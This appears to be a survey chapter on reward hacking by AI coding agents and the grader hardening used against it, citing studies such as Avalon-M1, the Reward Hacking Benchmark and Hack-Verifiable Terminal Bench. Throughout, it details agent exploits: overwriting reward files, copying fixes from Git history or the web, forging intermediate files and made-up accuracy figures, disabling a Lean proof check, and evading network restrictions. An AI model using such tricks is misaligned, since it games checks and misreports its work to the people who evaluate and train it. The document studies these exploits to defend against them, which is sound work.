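A kernel can be correct and fast in isolation without speeding up the software it is meant for. Multi-step SWE tests agents on complete software projects, which they change over 5 to 15 steps. For 18 of its 69 tasks, Zeng and colleagues removed the optimized code from a real library, such as BoringSSL for encryption or FFmpeg for video, and the agent has to speed the library up. An optimization step earns 1 if the library's output is still correct and the speedup exceeds the reference solution's, and 0 otherwise.

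The grader treats the agent's code as potentially hostile. It ignores any compiled program the agent left behind and rebuilds everything from source. It also builds its own timing code and copy of the reference library. It runs the result as an unprivileged user that cannot read the expected outputs or write to the reward file, and it stops the agent's processes before calculating the reward.

Finally, the grader confirms that the function it times is the one the library calls. Without this check, an agent could write a fast function for the timer while the rest of the library kept using the slow one. A launch check might not detect this, since the fast function does run during the test.

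Zeng and colleagues divide the shortcuts they block into four kinds. They looked for weaknesses by attacking early versions of their own graders across the whole benchmark. The table gives one successful attack of each kind.

| Shortcut | Attack that worked | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the grader | A background process overwrote the reward file with a 1 | The score travels through a channel the agent cannot write to |
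| Memorizing expected outputs | A cache returned stored results for repeated inputs | The grader changes the input on every timed call |
| Delegating the work | A small program ran the official software, which the attackers had hidden in a compressed file | The grader scans every file the agent can write, including inside compressed files |
| Passing checks without doing the work | A configuration setting turned off warnings about outdated code | The grader captures the warnings inside the running program |

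After each successful attack, they added a check and tested it on the attack and the reference solutions. Testing the reference solutions matters because a new check can also block honest work. When Zhong and colleagues automated a similar cycle of attack and repair on KernelBench, one patch blocked a legitimate way of loading kernels. The reference solution still passed because it did not load its kernels that way.

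Zeng and colleagues list examples of attacks but don't report an exploit rate, so their results don't show how often the nine models they tested tried to cheat or succeeded. The models produced correct output in 94.3% of 4,068 attempts at optimization steps, so a grader that tested only correctness would have accepted nearly all of them. Of the attempts that failed to earn the reward, 88.2% had correct output but were too slow.

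The agents' own reports were a poor substitute for grading. In a sample from all 69 tasks, the grader failed 57% of the steps that agents reported as complete without mentioning any shortcomings, compared with 65% of all steps.

The grader cannot fully determine whether an agent wrote the fast code or remembered it. The libraries are public, so their original optimized code may be in a model's training data. For one text-processing library, Zeng and colleagues measured what share of the agents' new lines appeared word for word anywhere in the original source. The median was 9% and the maximum 21%, and some of those matches were probably coincidences. This suggests the agents wrote most of the code themselves, although the measure misses remembered code that an agent reformatted or changed the names in.

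## Training environments: closing the routes to a stored answer

An agent can reproduce a published solution from memory, but often it can also find the solution while it works. Software-repair tasks are especially exposed to this. Developers usually build them from real bugs that a project has already fixed, so the fix is in the project's later history and on its public website. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how they tried to close such routes during a large training run.

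### Faults found during one training run

Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model from the company General Reasoning, on 147 environments covering areas such as software engineering, quantitative finance and mathematical proof. The model usually works as an organisation in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, and they all share files and a message board. Every agent runs on the same weights and gets the same credit for the organisation's total reward, so if one agent finds a leaked answer, training reinforces what all of them did.

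The trainer favours environments whose average reward has recently been changing, since a change suggests that the model is learning. If g is the recent trend in an environment's reward, the chance of picking that environment is proportional to e^(|g|/0.1). For example, if two environments had trends of 0.25 and 0.05, the trainer would pick the first e², or about 7.4, times as often as the second. A newly discovered hack also raises the average reward, so this rule could keep sending the model back to an environment where it had just learned to cheat. This is a good reason to keep auditing after training begins.

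Zarov and colleagues audited the environments before training and every one to three days during it. Each round covered between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. Programs searched the logs for signs of reward hacking, such as attempts to read the grader's files, downloads from code-hosting sites, and large clusters of sessions with exactly the same score. For the three best sessions in each environment, the researchers also rebuilt the submission and checked what it did. In all, they merged 305 fixes into 114 repositories containing the environments' code.

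| Fault | Example | Main remedy | Environment repositories fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference leakage | Feedback names the hidden tests | Return only correctness, scores and counts | 60 |
| Constant answers | A program that always reports an error earns much of the score | Give credit only for doing better than chance | 16 |
| Delegation | A server "written in Rust" launches a Python server | Check the source code and the build | 15 |
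| Recoverable solutions | The fix is in the project's later history | Add tests at submission, rewrite history, restrict the network | 14 |
| Reward design | The reward grows with the number of tool calls | Reward only the final result | 11 |
| Lookup tables | A program contains stored outputs for the public test cases | Change the inputs or generate new ones | 2 |

Each count is the number of environment repositories that received at least one fix for that fault. Some repositories received fixes for more than one fault, so the six counts add up to 118 although only 114 repositories received any fix. The counts are not exploit rates, because a repository counts once per fault regardless of how many tasks the fault affected or how often, if ever, agents exploited it. They also exclude fixes to the software that all the environments share.

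Reference leakage was the most widespread fault, and it was often accidental, caused by error reporting. In SWE-rebench V2, a public collection of software tasks, every failed submission returned the name of each hidden test and whether it had passed. An agent could work out where to look from a name like "leap_year_february". The environments now return only correctness, scores and counts. An agent can still learn from a score if it can keep revising and resubmitting its answer, so 48 environments also adopted a lock that stops repeat submissions from being graded.

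Agents can also build their own store of answers. In one environment, agents had to write a C compiler in a container that held both the test programs and an existing compiler, gcc. One agent ran gcc on the test programs and stored the outputs in a table. The grader renamed variables and changed the spacing to catch this, but the agent had designed its table to ignore such changes. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best legitimate compiler scored 289. When the researchers altered the programs more deeply, for example by adding statements that do nothing, the table failed on 98.6% of them. The researchers consider testing on newly generated programs the complete fix.

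A constant or random answer can earn credit without any leak. One cryptography grader multiplied the share of valid inputs that a program accepted by the share of invalid inputs that it rejected. A program that flips a coin gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on this measure. A common remedy is Youden's J:

J = share of valid inputs accepted + share of invalid inputs rejected − 1

The coin flip now gets 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and so does a program that accepts everything (1 + 0 − 1).

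Zarov and colleagues conclude that "every model-visible channel is a leak channel". In their run, answers leaked through feedback, metadata, error messages, files, repository history, the network and the model's memory of its earlier training. Their conclusion is a sensible starting assumption for developers, though the run doesn't prove that every such channel leaks in every environment.

### A bug that someone has already fixed

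Suppose an open-source weather library omitted 29 February from its monthly rainfall totals until its maintainers fixed the bug last March. To turn the bug into a task, a developer copies the project, sets the code back to the last version before the fix, and asks the agent to correct the total. The grader runs the tests the maintainers wrote for their fix.

Restoring an earlier version of the code may not remove the fix. Most projects use Git, which keeps a history of saved versions called commits. If the developer copied the whole history, the agent can search it for "February", find the commit from March and copy the change. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this repository-history mining. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes agents that found later commits in remote-tracking branches, which are local records of the public project's branches.

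This leak affected SWE-bench itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 report on the benchmark's GitHub page and reports that its successor, SWE-Bench Pro, later had the same problem. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed future history from its containers, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* also reports the leak in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual.

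Zarov and colleagues found several routes to a stored answer in training environments. SWE-Gym and OpenSWE included the full Git history. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from the MiMo collection, the finished code was still on the project's main branch. SWE-smith creates its tasks by inserting bugs into working code, but it had not committed the bugs, so one Git command would restore the working code.

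They fix this by rebuilding each repository so that the agent cannot reach anything later than the starting commit. In some environments, agents could also find the hidden tests, so those environments now copy the tests into a randomly named directory at submission and delete them after grading.

In the weather example, the agent would no longer find the March commit or the maintainers' tests in its container, but it could still look up the project on the web.

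### From history to the network

After researchers cleaned up the history in OpenSWE, an audit found that 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the project or its fix from GitHub. Those 24 sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other 42. They earned 87% of the total reward (13.9 of 16.0), so training on these sessions would mostly reinforce behavior that included a download. The downloads may not explain the whole gap in reward, because the two groups may have had tasks of different difficulty.

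The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team removed branches, tags and links to the public project from the repositories used to train its coding model. Later in training, agents tried to restore the links or download the project again. The team kept network access because agents also need it to install packages and read documentation, but blocked any tool call that contained both a link to a repository and a command or keyword for network access, such as "git" or "curl". The agent was then told that the action was prohibited.

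The developers say this effectively eliminated reward hacking, but they base that claim on a manual inspection of rollouts and report no exploit rates before and after. A text-matching rule can also miss a download phrased differently, and it may block a legitimate download of another library, depending on what it counts as a repository link.

Zarov and colleagues enforce their restrictions through a proxy outside the container. The proxy checks the agent's network requests rather than the text of its commands. Its rules can allow or deny a site, a page on that site, or a type of request. An environment can have broad access while it installs software, then switch to stricter rules before the agent's first command. The switch closes every connection opened under the old rules.

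For the weather library, the rules could deny the library's own page but allow a package registry, so that the agent can install the other software it needs. But the registry may also offer a newer release of the library that includes the fix. Zarov and colleagues found this problem in tasks written in the Go language, where a public package service offers later versions of the project the agent is supposed to repair. Copies of the project under other owners' names also contain the fix. The researchers therefore deny access to the project and its copies before applying the general permission for Go packages.

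A simpler policy is to let the agent reach nothing except the model it runs on. Dan and colleagues do this in SWE-Bench Pro V2, and Zeng and colleagues do it for 56 of their 69 tasks. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs and downloaded the task's own repository in 25. Their restrictions prevented all of these contacts and also blocked a request that Gemini had disguised as traffic to its own model.

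Without network access, some agents faked software they could not download. They edited stored copies of packages or invented a package version, and the tests in their container then passed. Dan and colleagues caught these cases by applying only the agent's code changes to a fresh container and running the tests there. *What Broke & Why* (2026), which describes training on SWE-bench tasks without a network, calls blocking network access "necessary but not sufficient".

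Network restrictions can also fail outright. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had got past their network restrictions during an evaluation, and METR judged that the agents' main motive was to understand how the scorer worked.

### What the stored answers were worth

Jain, of the coding company Cursor, measured how much agents gained from stored answers. In the restricted setup, the agent got a repository with no history, and a proxy blocked network access to everything except package registries. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

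| Agent | SWE-bench Pro, open | SWE-bench Pro, restricted | SWE-bench Multilingual, open | SWE-bench Multilingual, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7 | 54.0 | 79.2 | 71.6 |

The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point on either benchmark. The restricted setup also blocked honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation, so some of the losses may be unrelated to cheating. The gap also depends on the prompt, and agents attempted more hacks when told to work without stopping.

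Jain also had a language model examine 731 of Opus 4.8's attempts on SWE-bench Pro. It classified 57% as finding the fix on the public web and 9% as finding it in the repository's history. Of the successful attempts, 63% had retrieved the fix. Those attempts account for about 55 points of the 87.1-point score (0.63 × 87.1), yet the score fell by only 14 points when the routes were closed. If the restrictions affected only those attempts, the agent still solved, without those routes, about three-quarters of the tasks whose fix it had previously looked up.

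Dan and colleagues similarly found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved. When they blocked the site, the model still solved 237 of them (68%). A drop in score therefore greatly understates how often an agent looks up answers. The drop may be the more important figure for a benchmark, but in training, each successful lookup earns reward, even when the agent could have solved the task itself.

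### What enters the container, and when

Some tasks have no single correct patch to copy. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Niebres and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents show the judgment of senior engineers. Each of its 60 tasks is a deliberately vague request, such as "make this faster". A language model grades the result against a hidden list of criteria, which is the stored answer in this case.

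The grader inspects and runs the agent's work in the agent's own container, so the list must enter that container at some point. Heiner and colleagues copy it in only after the agent's turn ends, and stop any programs the agent left running before grading begins. During its turn, the agent has no repository history beyond its starting commit, no web search, and no connection except to its own model. The system also records signs of tampering, such as a reward file that existed before grading.

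*VibeTraining-Bench* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a small language model, training data and 16 to 24 hours to train the model to perform better on tasks such as software repair or mathematics. The obvious shortcut is to train on the test questions, as agents did in an earlier benchmark, PostTrainBench.

Peng and colleagues keep the test questions in a separate grading container. While working, the agent can request scores and transcripts for a different set of validation questions. When the agent submits its final model, the grader runs the test once and returns no feedback. This separation matters even for honest agents, because repeated feedback can lead them to choose a model that suits the validation questions unusually well. GPT-6 Astra had the highest or joint-highest validation score on four of the five tasks but the highest test score on only one.

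| Setup | Kept from the agent while it works | Where grading takes place | Network while it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon-M1 | Reference answers, hidden tests, later history | Hidden tests enter the container at submission | Off where possible, otherwise limited by site and type of request |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Hidden tests, the commit with the fix | Fresh container | Only the agent's own model |
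| sudo L7 | Grading criteria, later history | Criteria enter the agent's container after its turn | Only the agent's own model |
| VibeTraining-Bench | Test questions and test results | Separate container | No external access |

A patch or a trained model is easy to move to another container. The sudo L7 grader also checks how the agent worked and may need to run the application, so grading in the agent's container is more convenient but requires more care about what the agent leaves behind.

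None of these arrangements removes what a model already remembers. In one of the Avalon-M1 environments, agents bet on past cricket matches and won 61.8% of their bets, although the market odds implied 57.5%. Zarov and colleagues consider this consistent with the model remembering results from its earlier training. In a natural-disaster insurance simulator, they altered the historical storms slightly so that the model could not recognise particular seasons. In sudo L7, 38 of the 60 tasks come from private codebases, which a model is less likely to have seen. SWE-Bench Pro V2 lacks this protection because its projects and their fixes were public before the tested models appeared.

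Weak tests also remain a problem. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2 and, for 23 of them, found patches that passed the tests without doing the task. One task required a program that rewrites search queries, but a table of the 16 tested queries was enough to pass.

### What the restrictions cost

As on KernelBench, some checks in Avalon-M1 blocked honest work. Twenty-three environment repositories received fixes for a category of problems that includes blocked honest builds and results that the agent should have seen but couldn't. Some checks also rule out legitimate techniques. For example, Zarov and colleagues ban Rust's "unsafe" features to stop programs from handing their work to other software, but honest programmers sometimes use those features to make code faster.

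False alarms do particular harm in training. If eight rollouts solve a task, but four get a reward of 0 because they installed a package that set off an alarm, the model learns to avoid installing packages. Zarov and colleagues recommend measuring false alarms in real rollouts, treating most runtime warnings as information only, and repeating a check before it blocks anything.

Removing history also has a drawback, because engineers often read old commits to learn why someone wrote code a certain way. Jain's setup removes all history while the agent works, whereas the Avalon-M1 remedy removes only the history after the task's starting point.

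The network is the hardest channel to restrict without changing the task. In ordinary work, an engineer who discovered that the weather library's maintainers had fixed the February bug would install the new version. A developer who blocks this can measure whether an agent can fix the bug on its own, but not whether it would find the sensible solution. Partly for this reason, Jain prefers tasks from private codebases, where agents can use the web as they would at work without finding the fix there.

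## The Reward Hacking Benchmark: exploit rates before and after hardening

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, systematically compared exploit rates before and after hardening in 13 models from 2024 and 2025. The exploit rate is the share of runs with detected reward hacking. Four channel controls together reduced it from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. The Avalon-M1 and Qwen3-Coder-Next teams also closed many routes to stored answers but published no such comparison.

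### Six-step tasks with shortcuts

The benchmark has four families of tasks: preparing data and training a model on it, tracing a fault through service logs, making a program faster, and rebuilding a dataset from scattered files. Each family has six steps. An agent can do a step on its own or as part of a chain of two to seven steps, in which later steps need the files from earlier ones. The agent has a shell, a Python interpreter and 15 minutes per task, but no network access. The prompt doesn't mention cheating or monitoring.

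Every run gets separate scores for correctness and integrity. The grader checks correctness by hidden recomputation, in some steps on data the agent has never seen. To check integrity, a program searches the log of commands and file accesses for six kinds of exploit. A run can therefore be correct and still count as an exploit.

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Leakage | Copying the answer from a metadata file |
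| Tampering | Editing the timing script so that a program appears 5.1 times faster |
| Sequence manipulation | Reporting a model's accuracy without training the model |
| Proxy gaming | Submitting a one-entry report on 2.3 GB of data because the format check requires only one entry |
| Special-casing | Writing a document classifier that recognises only the five filenames in the visible tests |
| Denial of evaluation | Adding a retry loop that outlasts the time limit, so that the run counts as incomplete instead of failed |

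Sequence manipulation was the most common category, with 31% of exploits, followed by leakage with 24% and tampering with 19%.

Thaman describes a case of leakage by OpenAI's o3. The agent had to search a 50 MB service log and list the IDs of all requests that met certain conditions. Doing this honestly takes about eight tool calls. The agent instead listed the files in its task directory, found an index that the benchmark's developer had prepared for the grader, and copied the IDs from it in two calls. Because the IDs were correct, hidden recomputation could not detect the shortcut, which showed up only in the log of file accesses.

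In the other worked case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and report three measures of its accuracy. The agent read the script that checks submissions and saw that it checks for three numbers and a model file but never loads the model. It made up plausible numbers and created an empty file. The submission passed the visible script but was caught by hidden recomputation, in which the grader evaluates the model on its own data and compares the results with the report.

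Among models with visible reasoning, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, such as saving time. A developer who monitored only the reasoning would miss the other 28%. Thaman prints several examples but calls them verbatim in one place and "synthetic reconstructions" in another, so they are best read as illustrations.

### Forging an earlier step

In a chain, an agent might try to skip a slow step by making up the file that step should produce. Suppose that it has to clean a set of raw event logs, save the result as a table, and then calculate statistics from the table. It could invent a table with the right columns, and a check of the format alone would accept it. A grader can stop this with recomputed hashes:

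1. The grader cleans the raw logs itself, where the agent cannot interfere.
2. It calculates a hash of its own table and a hash of the agent's table.
3. If the hashes differ, it rejects the agent's table and the steps that depend on it.

A single wrong value changes the hash, so a made-up table fails even if it looks plausible. But the hash doesn't show that the agent produced the table, so an agent that found a copy of the correct one would pass without cleaning anything. Exact hashes also work only for outputs with one correct form. In the log tasks, for example, the agent has to identify the period when a fault occurred, and the grader accepts any answer within a tolerance.

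Forging intermediate files was the most common exploit in chains, even though the grader rejected the forgeries. The exploit rate includes these failed attempts, so it doesn't measure how often cheating succeeded.

### What each control achieved

Thaman tested four controls, separately and together:

- Reduced file access leaves the agent with only the inputs for the current step, a directory for its output and some scratch space. The grader's metadata is no longer in the container.
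- Randomised intermediate outputs have different file names in each version of a task, or contain a one-time code that the agent must carry into later files. A result stored from another version then doesn't fit.
- Step verification requires evidence that the agent carried out a step, such as a log from a particular tool or a token that the agent cannot forge. This is a proof-of-use check.
- Protected grading boundaries keep the grader outside the container, prevent the agent from changing the grading scripts, and reject any output that doesn't match the required format exactly.

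| Controls | Exploit rate | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Step verification | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Protected grading boundaries | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

Each control alone removed less than half of the exploits. The four separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the original rate of 6.5%, so some exploits must have been vulnerable to more than one control. If each control had removed the same share of the exploits left by the others as it removed on its own, the final rate would have been about 1.3% (6.5 × 0.63 × 0.80 × 0.58 × 0.68), slightly higher than the actual rate. Thaman didn't test the controls in pairs or threes, so the results don't show whether any of the four could be dropped.

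The success rate was 83.2% without the controls and 82.8% with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is encouraging, because an agent that depended on a shortcut to get the right answer should fail once the shortcut is gone. In the log task, o3 solved the problem honestly after Thaman removed the index.

The benefit a developer could expect from hardening other environments depends on how typical the benchmark's unprotected version is. Thaman says that this version follows common practice, as in SWE-bench, where agents can read test files in their workspace, and that it contains no exploits planted for the study. But the appendix says that it includes decoys, and that hardening removes a directory of them. If some of the exploits involved decoys, hardening would have reduced exploits less in a benchmark without them.

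### Do the rates fit the sample sizes?

Each model attempted 240 separate steps (10 versions of every task family) and 35 chains. Thaman counts each step and each chain as one observation, giving 275 per model. The paper's confidence intervals are consistent with a sample of that size, but some of its rates aren't.

DeepSeek-V3's reported exploit rate of 0.6% doesn't match a whole number of exploits in 275 observations, since one would give 0.4% and two would give 0.7%. Its rates for single task families are harder to explain. They range from 0.4% to 0.8% across the four families, but each family has 60 separate steps per model, so one exploit should give 1.7%, or slightly less if chains count too. Weighting or additional runs could produce these figures, but Thaman describes neither.

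The 6.5% is also puzzling, because the 13 models' individual exploit rates average only 4.6%. Including harder versions of the tasks, on which the average was 9.2%, could explain the higher figure, but should also have lowered the success rate. The success rate reported alongside the 6.5% is 83.2%, almost exactly the 13 models' average of 83.1%. If the true starting point was 4.6%, a fall to 0.8% would be a reduction of about 83% instead of 87.7%, so hardening would still have removed most detected exploits.

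The reported rates may also miss some exploits. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, all borderline. A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but with a sample that small, up to about 6% of unflagged runs could still contain one (at 95% confidence). That is nearly as high as the exploit rate before hardening. Thaman therefore treats the reported rates as lower bounds.

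### Harder tasks and longer chains

Every step also has a hard version, with 2 to 10 times as much data, tighter limits on time and memory, and more hidden checks. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the hard versions. The table shows seven of these models.

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
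| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to be significant on its own, since 1.8% of 275 observations is five exploits. The pattern across all the models is much stronger evidence.

Thaman attributes the increase on hard tasks to agents turning to exploits when these become simpler than honest work. Successful honest solutions took a median of 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. But a longer run also gives the agent more chances to find a shortcut. If every tool call carried the same small risk of an exploit, going from 12 to 23 calls would raise o3's rate from 11.8% to about 21%, close to the observed rate. The same calculation raises GPT-4o's rate only from 0.9% to 1.7%, far below the observed 4.1%. So length alone might explain the result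 for o3 but not for the models that seldom cheated on standard tasks. The hard versions also contain more decoys, which may weaken Thaman's claim that the available exploits stayed the same.

The two DeepSeek models in the table share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, while V3's later training relied mainly on example answers. Thaman considers the difference in their exploit rates strong evidence that reinforcement learning is associated with reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with evaluations, calls it "suggestive evidence" from one model family. The models' later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

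Exploit rates were also higher in longer chains. They were low for chains of one or two steps, rose moderately up to length four, jumped at length five and then levelled off. Thaman points out that step 5 is the first that the agent can't check for itself, because the grader uses hidden data or its own measurements. This is a plausible explanation for the jump, but the jump is based on few runs. Each model attempted five chains of each length, which makes 65 chains per length across all the models. The average exploit rate at length five was 8.1%, or about five chains out of 65, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 17%.

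### Fewer opportunities or less inclination?

Once the index is removed from the log task, agents can't copy the answers from it, whether or not they would have done so. Thaman changed neither the models nor the system prompt, so the agents were presumably as inclined to cheat in the hardened version as in the original. The fall in the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% measures how many opportunities the controls removed.

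In training or on a benchmark, removing opportunities to hack may be enough, since a hack that fails earns no reward. The agent's inclination to hack matters once it works in an environment that nobody has hardened. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists after the loophole is closed. Thaman's logs include attempts to open forbidden files, which would help show whether it does, but the paper doesn't report these attempts separately.

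*Coding or Cheating?* does count such attempts, and with much newer models. Its tasks are 20 real problems from Linux, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, in containers without network access or the repository's later history. Each of nine models tried every task three times. Nearly all the models looked for a stored answer that wasn't there. Typically, an agent began honestly, got stuck, and searched the repository's history for the fix, then Git's internal storage, and finally the rest of the disk. The only two tasks that drew no attempts were very simple: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label.

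These counts may be somewhat high, because the paper's rules flag some commands an engineer could run for honest reasons, such as listing the installed libraries. Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception among the models. Its only flagged commands concerned installed packages in a task about a broken build, where looking at packages is part of the job. But in Jain's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the same model often looked up the fix on the public web. The two studies used different tasks, prompts and software, so an agent that doesn't search for answers in one setting may still do so in another.

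Other recent results vary even more between models. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) counted the SWE-Bench Pro tasks on which at least one successful attempt involved deliberate cheating.

| Model | Tasks passed by cheating at least once |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2% |
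| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

These rates cover only tasks that the agents passed, so a task drops out of the calculation if an agent stops cheating and then fails it. This explains little of the improvement from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, because Fable 5 cheated on 67% of the tasks that both models passed. The models' unequal access to the network and to repository history is a bigger problem. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the low rates for the newest models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, to better alignment, because those models may have had fewer chances to cheat.

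### Planting a loophole to see who uses it

Researchers can compare agents' inclination to reward hack by giving every agent the same opportunity. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) adds its own loopholes to an existing task. A program relays all the agent's actions and records whether each one uses one of these loopholes, so no person or language model has to judge the transcript afterwards.

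They applied this method in May 2026 to text games such as Wordle, in which the player guesses a hidden word. Each agent could also use a simulated file system containing one of four kinds of loophole: the answer to the puzzle, source code that reveals a bug in the game, the opponent's secret instructions, or a file that lets the agent add to those instructions. The table gives the percentage of three-game runs in which the agent used the loophole at least once.

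| Model | Read the answer | Exploited a bug | Read opponent's instructions | Changed opponent's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 8 | 34 | 31 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60 | 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56 | 32 | 26 | 0 |
| Average of 12 models | 13 | 35 | 18 | 4 |

The average exploit rate was 17.2% overall, but the models differed in which loopholes they exploited. GPT-5.4 never read the answer file but exploited a bug in more than a quarter of runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro seldom exploited bugs but often interfered with its opponent. A single exploit rate would therefore not predict how any of these models behaves with a different kind of loophole.

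The games also allow a cleaner test of difficulty than Thaman's. Roth and colleagues made Wordle harder by reducing the number of guesses from six to as few as two, and left the loopholes as they were. For most models and games, harder puzzles led to more hacking. They also tried hiding the answer file more deeply, and hacking became less common. Two models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, read the file every time when the prompt told them where it was, and never when they had to find it. Even with a planted loophole, then, the exploit rate depends partly on how easily the agent finds it. (The agents may also have taken being told about the file as permission to read it.)

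In August, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) applied the method to more realistic work in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench 2.1, a benchmark of programming and system administration, and added a directory called "admin" containing the reference solution and the tests. The operating system recorded any access to those files. Each agent did each task under five sets of instructions, ranging from no warning to an explicit ban.

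| Model | No warning | "May include hacking vulnerability" | "May contain an information leak" | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read "admin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

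The general warning about a vulnerability roughly halved the rate for four of the five models. Roth and colleagues consider this the most realistic of the five conditions, because a developer who knew exactly where the leak was would remove it. Gemini's higher rate with the warning could be due to chance in a sample of this size, but the warning clearly didn't solve the problem. These results give more reason for hope about prompting than the 2025 METR figures in the first section, where asking agents not to cheat made almost no difference. The models, tasks and exploits were different, so the newer figures don't show that prompts have generally become more effective.

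The monitoring shows for certain that an agent opened a file, but not why. A note in the directory said that it held solutions and tests for validating the tasks, but didn't ask the agent to stay out. In the condition without a warning, some agents may have thought the directory was part of the material they were supposed to use. Claude Opus 5 told the user in one final report that it had read the reference solution, and offered to redo the task without it. In other cases the agent clearly knew about the restriction. GLM-5.2, which had been told not to read the contents of "admin", reasoned that it could still run the solution script.

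Half of the first accesses under the general warning came in the first quarter of a run. In *Coding or Cheating?*, by contrast, agents usually went looking for an answer after honest work had stalled. An agent that comes across the solution while exploring its files can access it before getting stuck.

Exploit rates for planted loopholes don't include the use of unplanned ones. If an agent passes a Terminal Bench task by exploiting a weak test and never opens "admin", the monitor records an honest run, so Roth and colleagues treat their rates as lower bounds too. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three models, asked to find exploits in the earlier Terminal Bench 2.0, found them in 47 of its 89 tasks. A language model confirmed these exploits, so the count is less certain than one based on access to a planted file. The developers of Terminal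 Bench revised 28 tasks for version 2.1, which should have removed some of the weaknesses.

Roth and colleagues also ran four of their five models, all except Gemini, on two other reward hacking benchmarks. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. The four models cheated on 78% to 100% of its tasks. In EvilGenie, a set of programming problems, they cheated on at most 2%. Of the four models, GLM-5.2 cheated the most often when it could read a planted solution, but the least often on ImpossibleBench.

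## BenchShield: which kinds of isolation close which routes

Thaman's experiment showed how much several controls can achieve together, but some of those controls combined several protections. Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026, not the group behind DeepEyes) estimated which past hacks each individual isolation mechanism would have prevented. Their software, BenchShield, checks for routes to an unearned reward before a run, then assesses whether the agent used one.

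### Full reward from an isolated grader

Zheng and colleagues begin with two hacks that earned full reward on Terminal-Bench 3, a harder successor to the benchmark in which Roth and colleagues planted their loopholes. The hacks succeeded even though Terminal-Bench now runs the agent and the grader in separate containers. When the agent finishes, the system copies only the files the task lists as deliverables into the grader's container.

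In one task, the agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose proofs are checked by a small core program called the kernel. The agent's submission turned on a debugging option that skips the kernel check, then supplied an invalid proof. The grader applied the submitted changes and rebuilt the project from scratch, as intended. Isolation protected the grader's own files, but the setting that disabled its check was part of the submission.

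The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a stricter procedure for proofs that may be malicious, including unreviewed proofs by AI. A tool called comparator builds the submission in a sandbox and exports the finished proof. It then runs the kernel on that proof outside the sandbox, where the submitted code can't interfere, and confirms that the theorem is the one the developer asked for.

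In the other task, the agent had to work out which of a telecom company's billing records belonged to the same customer. Terminal-Bench 3 gives agents internet access, and this agent found the task's public repository, downloaded the correct groupings and converted them to the required format. The resulting file passed all ten tests, and nothing in it showed where the groupings came from. Another run earned the same reward by working from the records.

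### Seven conditions for a trustworthy score

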